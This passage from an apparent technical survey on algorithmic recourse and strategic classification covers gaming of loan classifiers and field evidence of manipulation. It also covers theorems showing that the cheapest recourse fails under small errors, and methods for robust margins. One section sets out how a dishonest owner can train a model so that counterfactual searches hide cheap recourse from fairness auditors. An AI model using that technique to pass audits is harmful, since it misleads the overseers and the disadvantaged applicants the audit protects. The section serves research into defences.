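A designer cannot, in general, learn these directions from passive observation, so one who succeeds must have learned them another way, such as by experiment. The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect by changing its cause in some way, which fails in unusual cases, such as when a cause makes the outcome more variable without changing its average. Miller and colleagues also caution that their result does not make good incentives impossible or even computationally hard to design. A bank can run trials or draw on what it already knows about lending, but it cannot expect a good fit to past data to show which features are worth rewarding.

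A tempting shortcut is to use only cause variables in the classifier. This is neither necessary nor always wise, since a classifier that uses nothing but an effect variable can still bring about improvement. Miller and colleagues give a model with a cause X, an outcome Y and an effect Z:

Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise

The decision-maker rewards people for Z alone. Changing X by a and Z by b costs ½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where the C's are constants and C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response changes X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁, and Y rises by as much as X does. If C₁₂ is zero, people change only Z, so everyone games the classifier. If C₁₂ is negative, raising both features together costs less than raising each separately. For instance, with C₁₁ = 1, C₁₂ = −1 and C₂₂ = 2, raising Z by 1 costs 1 if X stays fixed but only 0.5 if X also rises by 1. People therefore raise both by 1, and Y improves by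 1 even though they are rewarded only for Z.

Costs matter in the same way in the running example, where raising income costs less than padding once a unit of padding costs more than half as much as a unit of income. If padding cost 0.6 a unit instead of 0.1, the applicant would earn a raise to meet the same threshold of 4. A bank may therefore be able to turn gaming into improvement without changing its classifier, by making padding more costly, for instance by asking where a recent deposit came from.

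### A classifier that withstands gaming

These ideas make it possible to say what it would mean for a classifier to be robust to people who act on its explanations. No action that an applicant can afford, and that leaves the true outcome unchanged, should win her acceptance. In the notation of the recourse problem, for every applicant whom the classifier rejects and who would not repay,

h(CF(x, a)) = 0 for every action a with cost(a; x) ≤ B and Y(a) = 0

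where B is the most she would spend, CF(x, a) is the set of features she ends up with, and Y(a) is her true outcome after the action. The actions have to include ones that alter only the record, such as forging a payslip. The condition covers only people who would not repay because a sound borrower who pads to get past an inflated threshold is also gaming, but accepting her is the right decision.

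A classifier can resist gaming completely by rejecting everyone, so the next table also gives the cost to a qualified person. The assumptions are the same as before: savings start equal to income, padding costs 0.1 a unit up to a limit of 2, and nobody forges documents.

| Rule | Can padding get a non-payer accepted? | Cost to a person with income 2 and savings 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 4 | Yes | 0 |
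| Total of at least 6 | No | 0.2 |
| Income of at least 2 | No | 0 |
| Reject everyone | No | She cannot get in |

Standard adversarial robustness is a different requirement. It demands that the classifier give the same answer for every x′ within some distance ε of x:

h(x′) = h(x) whenever d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Standard robustness requires a classifier to keep its decision the same within a set distance of an applicant, regardless of the true outcome or how hard the change is for the applicant. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant with income 1 and savings 1, and its classifier is robust within a distance of 1.5 from her. An income of 2 with savings of 2 is 1.41 away, so the classifier would have to reject her even after a real improvement, such as an honest raise. An income of 1 with savings of 3 is 2 away, so the classifier could still accept her if she gamed it by borrowing from a relative. Adversarially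 robust recourse is a property of the advice, not of the classifier.

The bank cannot tell from the classifier alone whether it withstands gaming. It also has to know which actions raise Y, the causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues describe, and how much money or effort each action takes for the people who might take it. The bank can also keep the classifier unchanged and recommend only actions that raise Y, which is called improvement-focused recourse. The bank then avoids recommending gaming, but an applicant who knows the threshold can still find a way to cross it without raising Y.

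### What people do when they know the rule

The most direct test of whether people game a known rule comes from Kenya, where lenders use records of phone use to decide on small loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these lenders and recruited 1,557 people around Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations kept the team from making loans, so they paid cash instead. In some weeks they offered a reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, to find out how easily people could change it. In others they offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the person as, for example, a high earner.

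For these guesses, the team randomly varied what participants saw and which scoring rule applied. Some participants saw only the reward, while others also saw how much each behaviour counted and had a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing it. The scoring rule was either an ordinary statistical one or one designed to account for gaming. For the second kind, the team assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. Under this assumption, a person changes a behaviour by β/α, where β is its weight in the rule and α measures how costly it is to change. The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. By the team's cost estimates, a typical person would respond with one extra call and about eleven fewer texts. The team set the gaming-resistant rule's weights to account for these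 responses, which kept most of the payment for calls (0.542) but cut the deduction for texts to about a quarter of its size (0.107).

The table shows the typical error of each rule, in dollars per weekly payment, for three targets: income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was around $3.

| Scoring rule | Participants did not see the rule | Participants saw the rule |
|---|---|---|
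| Ordinary | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Gaming-resistant | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent, while showing them the gaming-resistant rule raised that rule's error by 13 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of only about 8 per cent for a decision-maker who switches to the resistant rule and discloses it. Their figure is lower because it compares the resistant rule in the open with the ordinary rule in secret, and the resistant rule was more accurate than the ordinary one even in secret.

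The experiment shows that people can game a rule, and the team estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. The experiment is weaker evidence about how borrowers behave, because the team invited participants to imitate a high earner and nobody risked a debt. People who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in weeks without a reward, as the rule encouraged, but neither change was clearly different from zero. People who did not see the rule tended to change their behaviour in the wrong direction. These figures come from the 2020 version of a paper that the team has since revised, as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and then as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

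Government programmes provide evidence with real stakes. In Colombia, a score based on household characteristics determined who qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), whose work Björkegren and colleagues summarise, found that after local officials learned how the score worked, manipulation rose to the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. They also mention anecdotes of families hiding assets and even borrowing children. Because officials had learned the formula, applicants may not have been responsible for all of the manipulation. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that after a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

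Borrowers respond to lenders' rules too. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. This is close to the running example, although saving may have made some of those people safer borrowers. Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy Americans open credit lines just to improve their scores.

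American mortgages from the years before the 2008 financial crisis provide more troubling evidence. Garmaise (2015) found that borrowers' reported assets bunched just above lenders' thresholds, and that the loans in this group fell into arrears more often. Blackburn and Vermilyea (2012) compared incomes on mortgage applications with those home-buyers reported in a housing survey. The two matched until 2005–2006, when incomes on applications rose to 20 per cent above those in the survey. Both findings suggest that people falsified the figures.

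Credit scores are harder to fake than a stated income, but borrowers appear to have inflated them too. Some paid to become authorised users of a stranger's credit card, so that the stranger's good history would count towards their own score. Keys and colleagues (2010) studied loans that required little documentation, which lenders could easily sell to investors if the borrower scored at least 620. The number of loans jumped at 620, and borrowers who scored 620 to 625 defaulted more often than those who scored 615 to 619. Keys and colleagues blamed lenders for checking less carefully when they planned to sell a loan. The same pattern would appear if borrowers had pushed their scores just over 620, and default rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

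Data from Florida for 2005 to 2008 provide more direct evidence of manipulation by borrowers. Those who stood to save the most interest from a higher score tended to see their scores fall furthest in the first two years after taking out the loan, as one would expect if they had raised their scores only for the application. But these borrowers mostly started with low scores, and house prices collapsed in the same period, so financial distress may explain part of the fall even after statistical adjustment.

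### Evidence on individual advice is thin

None of these studies gave rejected applicants personal recommendations and then tracked whether the applicants gamed the classifier or actually improved. Participants knew a general rule, or part of one, and had to work out how to respond, whereas with recourse the bank works that out for them. The earnings calculator in the Kenyan experiment comes closest to recourse because it let people test particular changes, but they still had to choose which changes to try.

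That difference could matter, because people seem to be bad at working out the best response. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative on a college application. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weight an AI system gave each part of the application and had 10 hours to divide among the parts. The score for each part rose by 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 for the next four, and 1 after that.

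| What participants saw | Best possible answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 | 11 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 | 19 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 | 23 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, by about four hours on average when there were four parts. In that group, 18 of the 24 also put time into the least important part, a LinkedIn profile, although any time spent there was wasted. The task was hypothetical and did not distinguish polishing a CV from becoming a better candidate. But the results suggest that people who know only a rule's weights exploit it less well than in the models of Hardt and Milli, where everyone finds the easiest way to be accepted.

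Ebrahimi and colleagues show mathematically that a decision-maker can end up worse off when people respond poorly to a classifier than when everyone responds perfectly, because qualified people who misjudge the weights may fall short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it.

A recommendation such as "spend eight hours on the interview" would remove most of these errors. If gaming is the easiest way to be accepted, recourse could therefore lead to more of it than publishing the weights would. If the bank recommends only real improvements, recourse could instead reduce gaming, because people who would otherwise have guessed would have an honest route to follow. Researchers have mostly explored these possibilities with simulated applicants. For instance, in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn that recourse may lead people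 to open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. They study the problem by calculating how applicants in credit datasets would respond if each carried out the recommended action in full. To find out what real applicants do, a lender would have to give some of them personal advice and others only the general rule, then compare how many in each group repay.

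## Why the cheapest recommendation fails under small errors

Recourse can also fail for an applicant who follows it honestly, if the bank's figures for her were slightly wrong. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that the recommendation that requires the least effort always has this weakness, under conditions that most recourse researchers assume.

### The people the applicant might really be

The first step is to choose the uncertainty set, B(x). Research on adversarial attacks usually takes every point within some distance ε of the reported features x:

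B(x) = {x + Δ : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε}

Here Δ is a list of errors, one for each feature, and ‖Δ‖ is its overall size. With two features, B(x) is a disc. If ε = 0.1, the disc around the applicant with income 1 and savings 1 includes a person with income 0.93 and savings 0.93. It also includes a person with income 0.93 and savings 1.07, who is less plausible because people who earn less tend to save less.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore treat an error like a small recourse action and let its consequences spread through the structural causal model:

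B(x) = {CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε}

The bank computes a member of this set by calculating the applicant's background factors from her reported features, adding Δ to the equations, and recalculating every feature. In the running example, errors of Δ₁ and Δ₂ give an income of 1 + Δ₁ and savings of 1 + Δ₁ + Δ₂, so an error in income changes savings too. The disc becomes an ellipse of the same area. It reaches about 0.16 from the centre towards people who have more of both or less of both, but only about 0.06 towards people who have more of one and less of the other. It still contains the person with 0.93 of each, but no longer contains the person with savings of 1.07.

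The shape of the set affects the decision because errors that move together add up. The applicant's total can be at most 0.14 lower than reported within the disc, but up to 0.22 lower within the ellipse. If the equations are nonlinear, the shape also varies from person to person. For example, if savings were the square of income, an extra 0.1 of income would add 0.21 to savings at an income of 1 and 0.61 at an income of 3.

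The causal set suits real changes in circumstances, such as a cut in working hours that lowers income and then savings, better than it suits clerical errors. A typing mistake that overstates income by 0.1 doesn't change the savings figure, so an applicant whose true income is 0.9 and whose savings are 1 falls outside the causal set when ε is 0.1. A bank worried about both kinds of error would need a larger ε, about 0.16 in this example, to cover the whole disc.

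### The theorem and its proof

In symbols, a recourse action a is adversarially robust if

h(CF(x′, a)) = 1 for every x′ in B(x)

The adversarially robust recourse problem is to find the cheapest feasible action that meets this condition.

In this definition an action is a change, such as "raise your income by 1", not a target, such as "reach an income of 2". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose this form deliberately. If the bank set a target for every feature, everyone who followed the advice would have the same features and errors would have no effect. A target for income alone gives partial protection, because it cancels an error in her income but not an error in the part of her savings that income does not explain.

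The cheapest recommendation for the applicant is a raise of 1, which should bring her income and savings to 2 each. Suppose both are really 0.99 before the raise. She then ends up with 1.99 of each, a total of 3.98, and the classifier rejects her. If only the income figure was wrong and her savings really are 1, her total is 3.99 and she is still rejected. If the error were 0.01 in her favour, she would be accepted.

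Theorem 1 generalises this. It has three conditions:

1. The cost of an action is strictly convex in the size of its changes, and changing nothing costs least.
2. If a change is feasible, any fraction of that change is feasible too.
3. Each feature is a function of its causes plus a background factor, as in savings = income + background factor.

Then for every ε above zero, B(x) contains someone for whom the cheapest valid action fails.

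The proof is easiest when no feature influences another, so that an action θ simply takes x to x + θ. Let θ* be the cheapest valid action, and suppose that it is adversarially robust. Pick a fraction t so close to 1 that (1 − t)‖θ*‖ is at most ε, and consider a person who starts slightly further back, at x′ = x − (1 − t)θ*. This person belongs to B(x), so θ* must work for them:

h(x′ + θ*) = h(x + tθ*) = 1

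But the original applicant also reaches x + tθ* if she carries out only the fraction t of her advice, so that smaller action is valid for her. It is feasible by the second condition and costs less than θ* by the first. This contradicts the assumption that θ* is the cheapest valid action, so θ* cannot be robust.

In the running example, a raise of 1 from an income of 0.99 gives the same final income as a raise of 0.99 from an income of 1. If that income were enough, the bank would have recommended the smaller raise. Searching for the lowest-cost recommendation removes all the slack that would protect against errors.

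The argument also holds when features influence one another, as long as the equations relating them are continuous. It then uses errors that make the features named in the advice start slightly further back and leave the other background factors unchanged. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead prove the causal case by making the change in just one feature smaller. Their proof requires the cost to fall when only that feature changes less, which their first condition does not quite guarantee. Shortening the whole action avoids this problem.

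### Which conditions matter

A cost is strictly convex if a change halfway between two others always costs less than their average. The experiments in the same paper measure cost with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes and is not strictly convex. For example, raises of 1 and 3 cost 1 and 3, and a raise of 2 costs 2, exactly their average. No norm is strictly convex, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list weighted norms among the costs that satisfy the condition. This error doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the fact that a smaller version of an action costs strictly less. That is true of every norm, and it is how they explain the condition in words.

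The second condition is more restrictive, because many real changes come in fixed steps. Suppose the applicant's employer gives raises only in steps of 0.3. Three steps bring her total to 3.8, which the classifier rejects, and four bring it to 4.4. The cheapest valid advice is then a raise of 1.2, which survives any error in the causal set with ε up to about 0.18. With steps of 0.25, however, four steps bring her to exactly 4 and leave no slack. Advice to finish a degree or close a credit card may therefore happen to be robust, but the bank cannot rely on that.

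### How little it takes in practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how fragile recommendations are on five datasets, two with causal graphs from earlier research and one with a simulated causal model.

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Features a person could change | Causal effects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Number of prior convictions (downwards) | Yes |
| Adult (census) | High income | Education, weekly working hours | Yes |
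| Loan (partly synthetic) | Loan approval | Education, income, savings (upwards) | Yes |
| South German Credit | Credit risk | Duration and amount of the loan | No |
| Bail (North Carolina) | Reoffending | Years of school (upwards), prison rule violations (downwards) | No |

On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network and computed the cheapest recourse for people the model rejected. They then adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, which usually looks for a small change that flips a classifier's decision, to search for the smallest error Δ that would leave a person rejected even after they carried out the recourse in full.

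Errors of between about 0.01 and 0.000001 standard deviations were enough to make the recommendation fail. An error of 0.01 standard deviations is about seven minutes of work a week in the Adult data and 28 Deutsche Marks in loan size in the German data. An attack may miss the smallest harmful error, so even smaller errors could make the recommendation fail.

The logistic regressions were especially brittle. Their recourse problem has a single lowest point, which the search finds almost exactly, whereas the search on a neural network tends to stop somewhere slightly worse and so leaves a little slack by accident. By the theorem, a perfect search would leave no tolerance at all, so the measured sizes probably reflect the precision of the search more than anything about lending or bail. The set-up also favours fragility, because the team let counts and categories take fractional values. A person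 could be told to have 1.37 fewer prior convictions, although nobody can reduce their past convictions by any amount. Whole-number advice would have had more slack.

A worst-case error may also be an unlikely one. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, ask instead how often random errors defeat the advice. They have in mind an applicant who aims for a raise of $500 and gets $505 or $499.95, but the calculation is the same for errors in the starting figures if features are independent. For a linear score with normally distributed errors,

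failure rate = 1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))

where s is how far above the threshold the advice aims, σ is the standard deviation of the error in each feature, ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the advice aims exactly at the threshold, s is zero and the failure rate is one half, however small the errors are. So the cheapest advice fails in a typical case as well as in the worst one. A modest margin helps a great deal, though. With errors of 0.1 in each feature, an applicant who aims for a total of 4.2 instead of 4 fails only about 8 per cent of the time. Some applicants might sensibly accept that risk rather than pay for complete protection.

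Errors in real files can be much larger than these. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) studied records with missing values, which organisations often fill in with estimates. In one case, with the same threshold as the running example, a person has features 1 and 1, but the first value is missing and the software estimates it as 2. The advice is then to raise the second feature by 1, which brings the person's total to 3 instead of the intended 4.

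Researchers tested ten methods on four datasets, covering wine, diabetes, concrete and a power plant, after removing between one and three values from each record and filling in the gaps. Almost all the recommendations worked for the filled-in record. With one missing value, the ordinary methods' recommendations worked for the true record in a median of 71 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for methods built to withstand changes in the model. With three missing values, the figures fell to 59 and 70 per cent. Three missing values is a harsh test for the power plant data, which has only four features, and none of the datasets concerns lending. But the gap between the two groups suggests that a safety margin for one kind of error also helps against another.

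### When robust advice exists

A bank might hope that if everyone has some form of recourse, it can add a margin and give everyone robust recourse. Proposition 1 in the paper by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rules this out, even if people can change every feature. Their counterexample is a classifier that accepts a person when

sin(2πx₂/γ) ≥ 0

where x₂ is one of two features and γ is smaller than ε. (The printed formula misplaces γ and π, and this version gives the result they describe.) The sine wave divides people into narrow stripes, each γ/2 wide, that the classifier accepts and rejects in turn. Everyone in a rejected stripe is a short step from an accepted one, so everyone has recourse. But an uncertainty set of radius ε is wider than any stripe. Wherever an action moves the set, part of it lands in a rejected stripe, so nobody has robust recourse.

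Suppose, unrealistically, that a bank accepts people whose savings in pounds end in 00 to 49 and rejects those whose savings end in 50 to 99. No applicant is more than £50 from acceptance, but if the savings figure may be wrong by £30 in either direction, no savings target guarantees acceptance. Robust advice is possible only if the classifier gives a favourable answer throughout at least one uncertainty set in the feature space, and a highly irregular model may have few such sets or none.

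Proposition 2 implies that the bank can give every applicant a recommendation that withstands small errors if the causal equations are linear, people can change every feature, and the classifier accepts the whole uncertainty set around some person x⁺. The bank tells each applicant to make up the difference between their own features and those of x⁺. Linear equations give everyone's uncertainty set the same shape, so this advice moves the applicant's set exactly onto the accepted one. With nonlinear equations this can fail, because an applicant's set may be larger than the one around x⁺ and cross the decision boundary.

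People cannot change their age or race, so Proposition 2 rarely applies as it stands. Proposition 3 needs only one actionable feature, provided that the classifier and the causal equations are linear and the feature is unbounded. Each unit of change then moves the score by a fixed amount, so a large enough change will clear any margin. The one exception is a feature whose effects on the score cancel out. For example, if a classifier scored income minus savings, a raise that increased both by the same amount would not change the score.

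The requirement that the feature have no limit is hard to meet. Someone at the top of a pay scale may be able to raise her income from 1 to 2 and no further. If her savings change only through her income, she can reach a total of exactly 4, which gives her ordinary recourse but no robust recourse for any ε. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also set limits in their experiments, capping working hours at 100 a week and not letting convictions fall below zero. Adding a margin can therefore leave some applicants with no recourse, and they are likely to be those who could only just have qualified without it.

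The causal model may also be wrong, and requiring an action to work under every possible model can again leave people with no options. If savings did not follow income, a raise of 1 would bring the applicant to a total of 3. Bringing both income and savings to 2 works under either assumption, but takes more effort. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for sets of causal graphs that fit the same data equally well. In one deliberately difficult example with 20 possible graphs, all 100 simulated applicants had an action that worked under at least 60 per cent of the graphs, but only 38 had one that worked under at least 90 per cent.

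In another of their benchmarks, with 1,000 simulated applicants, relaxing the requirement raised the number who received advice from 341 to 436. But the number whose advice worked under the true model fell from 251 to 184, so the advice failed for more than half of the people who received it.

Even a robust recommendation holds only for the errors that the bank anticipated. With ε = 0.1, a raise of 1.12 is robust for the applicant in the running example. It takes her reported total to 4.24, and the worst error in the causal set lowers that by 0.22. But if rising rents reduce her savings by 0.05 a month and the raise takes five months to arrive, her total will be 3.99. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that for any fixed ε, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. Giving her new advice may not help, since the new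 action also takes time and the trend continues. De Toni and colleagues propose building the uncertainty set from a forecast of the applicant's features on the day she finishes, which is sensible if the bank can make a decent forecast.

### Advice that works and advice that costs the same

Researchers use "robust" for other properties of recourse, and these can hold where adversarial robustness fails. One is the stability of its cost: whether similar people face a similar amount of effort when each receives their own advice. Write r(x) for the lowest cost at which a person with features x can get accepted. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measure instability as the largest difference between the applicant's cost and that of anyone in her uncertainty set:

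δ(x) = max |r(x′) − r(x)| over x′ in B(x)

In the running example, the applicant needs a raise of 1, and her neighbour with 0.99 of each feature needs a raise of 1.01. The required raise is nearly the same for both, but the raise recommended to the applicant would be too small for her neighbour.

Two further results connect the properties. By Proposition 7, if someone in the uncertainty set has no recourse, so that δ(x) is infinite, no robust action exists, since it would have to work for that person too. Proposition 8 applies when everyone in the set has the same feasible actions at the same costs. No one's minimum cost can then exceed the cost of a robust action, so neither can δ(x). This limit is loose; in the running example with ε = 0.1, the cost varies by about 0.11, while the limit is about 1.11.

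A third property is robustness to input changes. In the taxonomy Kostrzewa (2026) adopts in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, this means that similar people receive consistent explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can guarantee this for every model while also always pointing people towards recourse.

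Their example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The shortest route to acceptance is to lighten the person if they are slightly lighter than the background and to darken them if they are slightly darker, so the advice has to switch direction somewhere in between. But the effort is almost the same on either side of the switch, and advice to lighten the person by a generous amount would work for both pictures. This impossibility therefore does not rule out adversarially robust recourse.

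These ideas also apply to fairness, because two applicants who differ only in gender are similar in every respect that should count. *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) builds protected characteristics into the measure of similarity and shows that treating similar individuals fairly is then a special case of adversarial robustness.

### A model trained to hide cheap recourse

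Auditors can look for discrimination by comparing the average cost of recourse between groups. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest model owner could pass such an audit. To favour one group, the owner trains the model together with a single small perturbation δ, a fixed list of changes to the features. The owner trains for accurate predictions, a small δ, equal average recourse costs for both groups on their real data, and much lower costs for the favoured group when the search for recourse starts from x + δ. In one illustration, changing a male applicant's age by half a year gives him low-cost recourse.

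The trick works because a search that follows the slope of the objective can stop at a low point that is not the lowest one. The owner shapes the model so that a search from a person's real data x ends at a distant low point, while a search from x + δ ends at a nearby one. The auditor searches from x and finds that everyone would need to make large changes. The owner adds δ for the people it wants to help.

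Slack and colleagues tested four search methods on two datasets. The table shows the factor by which adding δ reduced the size of the change the favoured group needed for recourse.

| Search method | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter's search | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| Wachter's search, favouring fewer changes | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Search guided by typical examples | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| DiCE | 4.5 | 2.0 |

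The often-quoted twentyfold reduction in the change that recourse requires is one of eight results, and the other seven range from 1.8-fold to 4.5-fold. It comes from data in which each record is an American community and the model predicts violent crime, with majority-Black communities as the protected group. On the credit data, where women were the protected group, the required change fell by about half. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of features the search could use, which was 99 for the crime data and 7 for the credit data.

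For two of the four methods on the credit data, the perturbations added up to more than two standard deviations across seven features, which someone checking the file might notice. In most cases, though, the models appeared fair and lost little accuracy. With Wachter's search on the crime data, the average recourse cost was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the non-protected group, but adding the perturbation δ lowered the non-protected group's cost to 1.8.

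That last figure measures the distance from the original features, not from the perturbed ones. Recourse at a cost of about 1.8 was therefore available to the favoured communities, but the auditor's search had failed to find it. The attack makes the search results unstable, not the minimum costs. A search guaranteed to find the cheapest action would expose the attack, so Slack and colleagues call for methods with that guarantee. By Theorem 1, however, the cheapest action is also the one that the smallest error can undo. An auditor should therefore look for the true minimum cost, while a bank that advises applicants should add a margin to it.

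Simpler defences work to varying degrees. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the starting point of Wachter's search, the reduction fell from 20.1 times to 1.2, but the model's accuracy dropped from about 81 to 75 per cent. Starting the search from the average accepted record hardly helped, as the reduction was still 16.9 times. The manipulation also weakened when the search could use fewer features or when the model was smaller, though a model with a quarter of the parameters was only 72 per cent accurate.

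A dishonest provider may not need a specially trained model, because most applicants have many valid counterfactuals and the provider can pick the ones that make it look good. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that such selection is hard to detect even for an auditor with full access to the procedure, because honest choices about how to generate explanations often change their measured quality more than cherry-picking does. It recommends fixing the procedure in advance over trying to detect abuse afterwards.

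### Robust advice for people who cannot repay

Theorem 1 concerns errors in the features and has no term for repayment, so it applies equally to gaming and honest effort. If an applicant borrows exactly 2 to inflate her savings, a shortfall of 0.01 would also make her plan fail. A margin would protect her plan but would not make her able to repay.

A failed recommendation does not necessarily mean that the classifier's decision was unfair to the applicant. If her true income was 0.99, the recommended raise brings it to 1.99, just short of the 2 she needs to repay, and the bank is right to refuse her. If her income was correct but her savings were 0.01 lower than reported, the raise brings her income to 2 and she can repay, but the bank still refuses her because her total is 3.99.

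## How to compute recommendations that hold in the worst case

A bank that wants its advice to hold despite small errors has to decide how much more to ask of the applicant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give an exact formula for this extra amount for linear models. For neural networks, they offer a search procedure that works well when the errors are small but has no guarantee.

### The margin for a linear model

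Suppose the classifier accepts a person with features x when w·x ≥ b, where w is the list of weights and b is the threshold. In the running example, w is (1, 1) and b is 4. Suppose also that the causal equations are linear, as savings = income + background factor is. Everyone in the uncertainty set is then the reported applicant plus the effects of some error Δ, and these effects simply add to the result of the action:

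CF(x′, a) = CF(x, a) + JΔ

The left side gives the features of a possible applicant x′ after she acts. On the right, CF(x, a) gives the features the bank expects based on its file. The Jacobian matrix J contains the amount each feature moves per unit of error in each causal equation. In the running example, where an error in income also moves savings, J has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

This person's score differs from the expected score by w·JΔ, which equals (Jᵀw)·Δ. Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and Jᵀw lists how far the score moves per unit of each error. Here Jᵀw is (2, 1), so each unit of error in income moves the score by 2 units.

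Among all errors of size ε or less, the most damaging one lowers the score by ε‖Jᵀw‖*. The star marks the dual norm, which is the largest value that (Jᵀw)·Δ can reach when ‖Δ‖ is at most 1. If the bank measures errors by Euclidean length, the dual norm is Euclidean length too. An action is robust exactly when even the worst-off person reaches the threshold:

w·CF(x, a) ≥ b + ε‖Jᵀw‖*

This is Proposition 4. The right side is a higher threshold, so the bank can run any ordinary recourse method with that threshold as the target to find the robust recommendation that takes the least effort.

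With ε = 0.1, the length of (2, 1) is 2.236, the margin is 0.224, and the target rises from 4 to 4.224. Each unit of extra income adds 2 to the applicant's total, so the recommended raise goes from 1 to 1.112. The worst-off person in the uncertainty set has an income of 0.911 and savings of 0.866. The raise brings her income to 2.022 and her savings to 1.978, which add up to exactly 4. Everyone in the set also ends up with an income above 2 and can repay, but the formula has no term for repayment, so this result depends on the numbers chosen.

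The margin depends on how the bank measures errors. If income and the background factor could both be off by 0.1 at once, the bank should measure Δ by its largest entry. The dual norm of (2, 1) is then 2 + 1 = 3, so the target becomes 4.3 and the raise becomes 1.15.

The margin also depends on whether the bank recommends a raise or sets a target income. With a target, only the error in the background factor remains, so Jᵀw is (0, 1), the margin is 0.1, and an income of 2.05 is enough. An applicant who really earns 1 then needs a raise of only 1.05, while one who really earns 0.9 needs 1.15. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues label J by the features that the action sets, which matters for targets like this one because J depends on which features are set. When the advice is a change, J is the same whichever features people change, because they add the change to their own starting figures.

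Only the target for advice rises. The classifier still accepts anyone with a total of 4. In strategic classification, the bank instead raised the decision threshold, and sound borrowers had to pad their savings to meet it. If the bank in this example also raised its decision threshold to 4.224, it would turn away a sound borrower with an income of 2 and savings of 2. The advice would also lose its margin, because 4.224 would be the lowest total the classifier accepts.

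The margin adds the same number of points for everyone, so it increases the required effort by the largest proportion for people who only just missed. Someone with an income and savings of 1.995 each would normally need a raise of 0.005, but under robust advice they need 0.117, 23 times as much. Proposition 6 in the same paper shows that the extra effort, as a share of the ordinary effort, is at most the margin divided by the points that the ordinary advice gains. This limit is 11 per cent for the applicant who starts with a total of 2, but over 2,000 per cent for the one who starts with 3.99. A bank could reasonably tell near-miss applicants both the minimum raise and the safe one, and let them choose.

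### A search for neural networks

A neural network has no fixed list of weights, so the effect of an error depends on where a person's features lie. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore search for an action that keeps the following quantity low:

cost(a; x) + λ · (largest loss for any x′ in B(x) after action a)

The loss is high when the network gives a person a low score, and the penalty weight λ sets how much acceptance counts against effort. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

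1. Start with no change.
2. Look for the worst-off person. Adjust the error Δ step by step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it back whenever its size exceeds ε.
3. If the classifier accepts that person after the action, stop and recommend the action.
4. Otherwise, move the action a small step in the direction that lowers the whole quantity, bring it back within the feasible range if necessary, and return to step 2.
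5. If the action has settled but the classifier still rejects the worst-off person, increase λ and continue.

In the running example, step 2 always finds the same person, with an income of 0.911 and savings of 0.866, and the raise grows to about 1.112. With a neural network, the worst-off person may change as the action changes, so the algorithm has to repeat the search.

Step 2 can miss the worst case because a neural network's loss can have several peaks within the uncertainty set, and a search that moves uphill may stop at a low one. If the classifier accepts the person at that peak but rejects someone at a higher one, the algorithm stops at step 3 and returns advice that fails for some members of the set. The search can therefore prove that an action is fragile, by finding a person whom the classifier rejects, but finding nobody does not prove the action robust.

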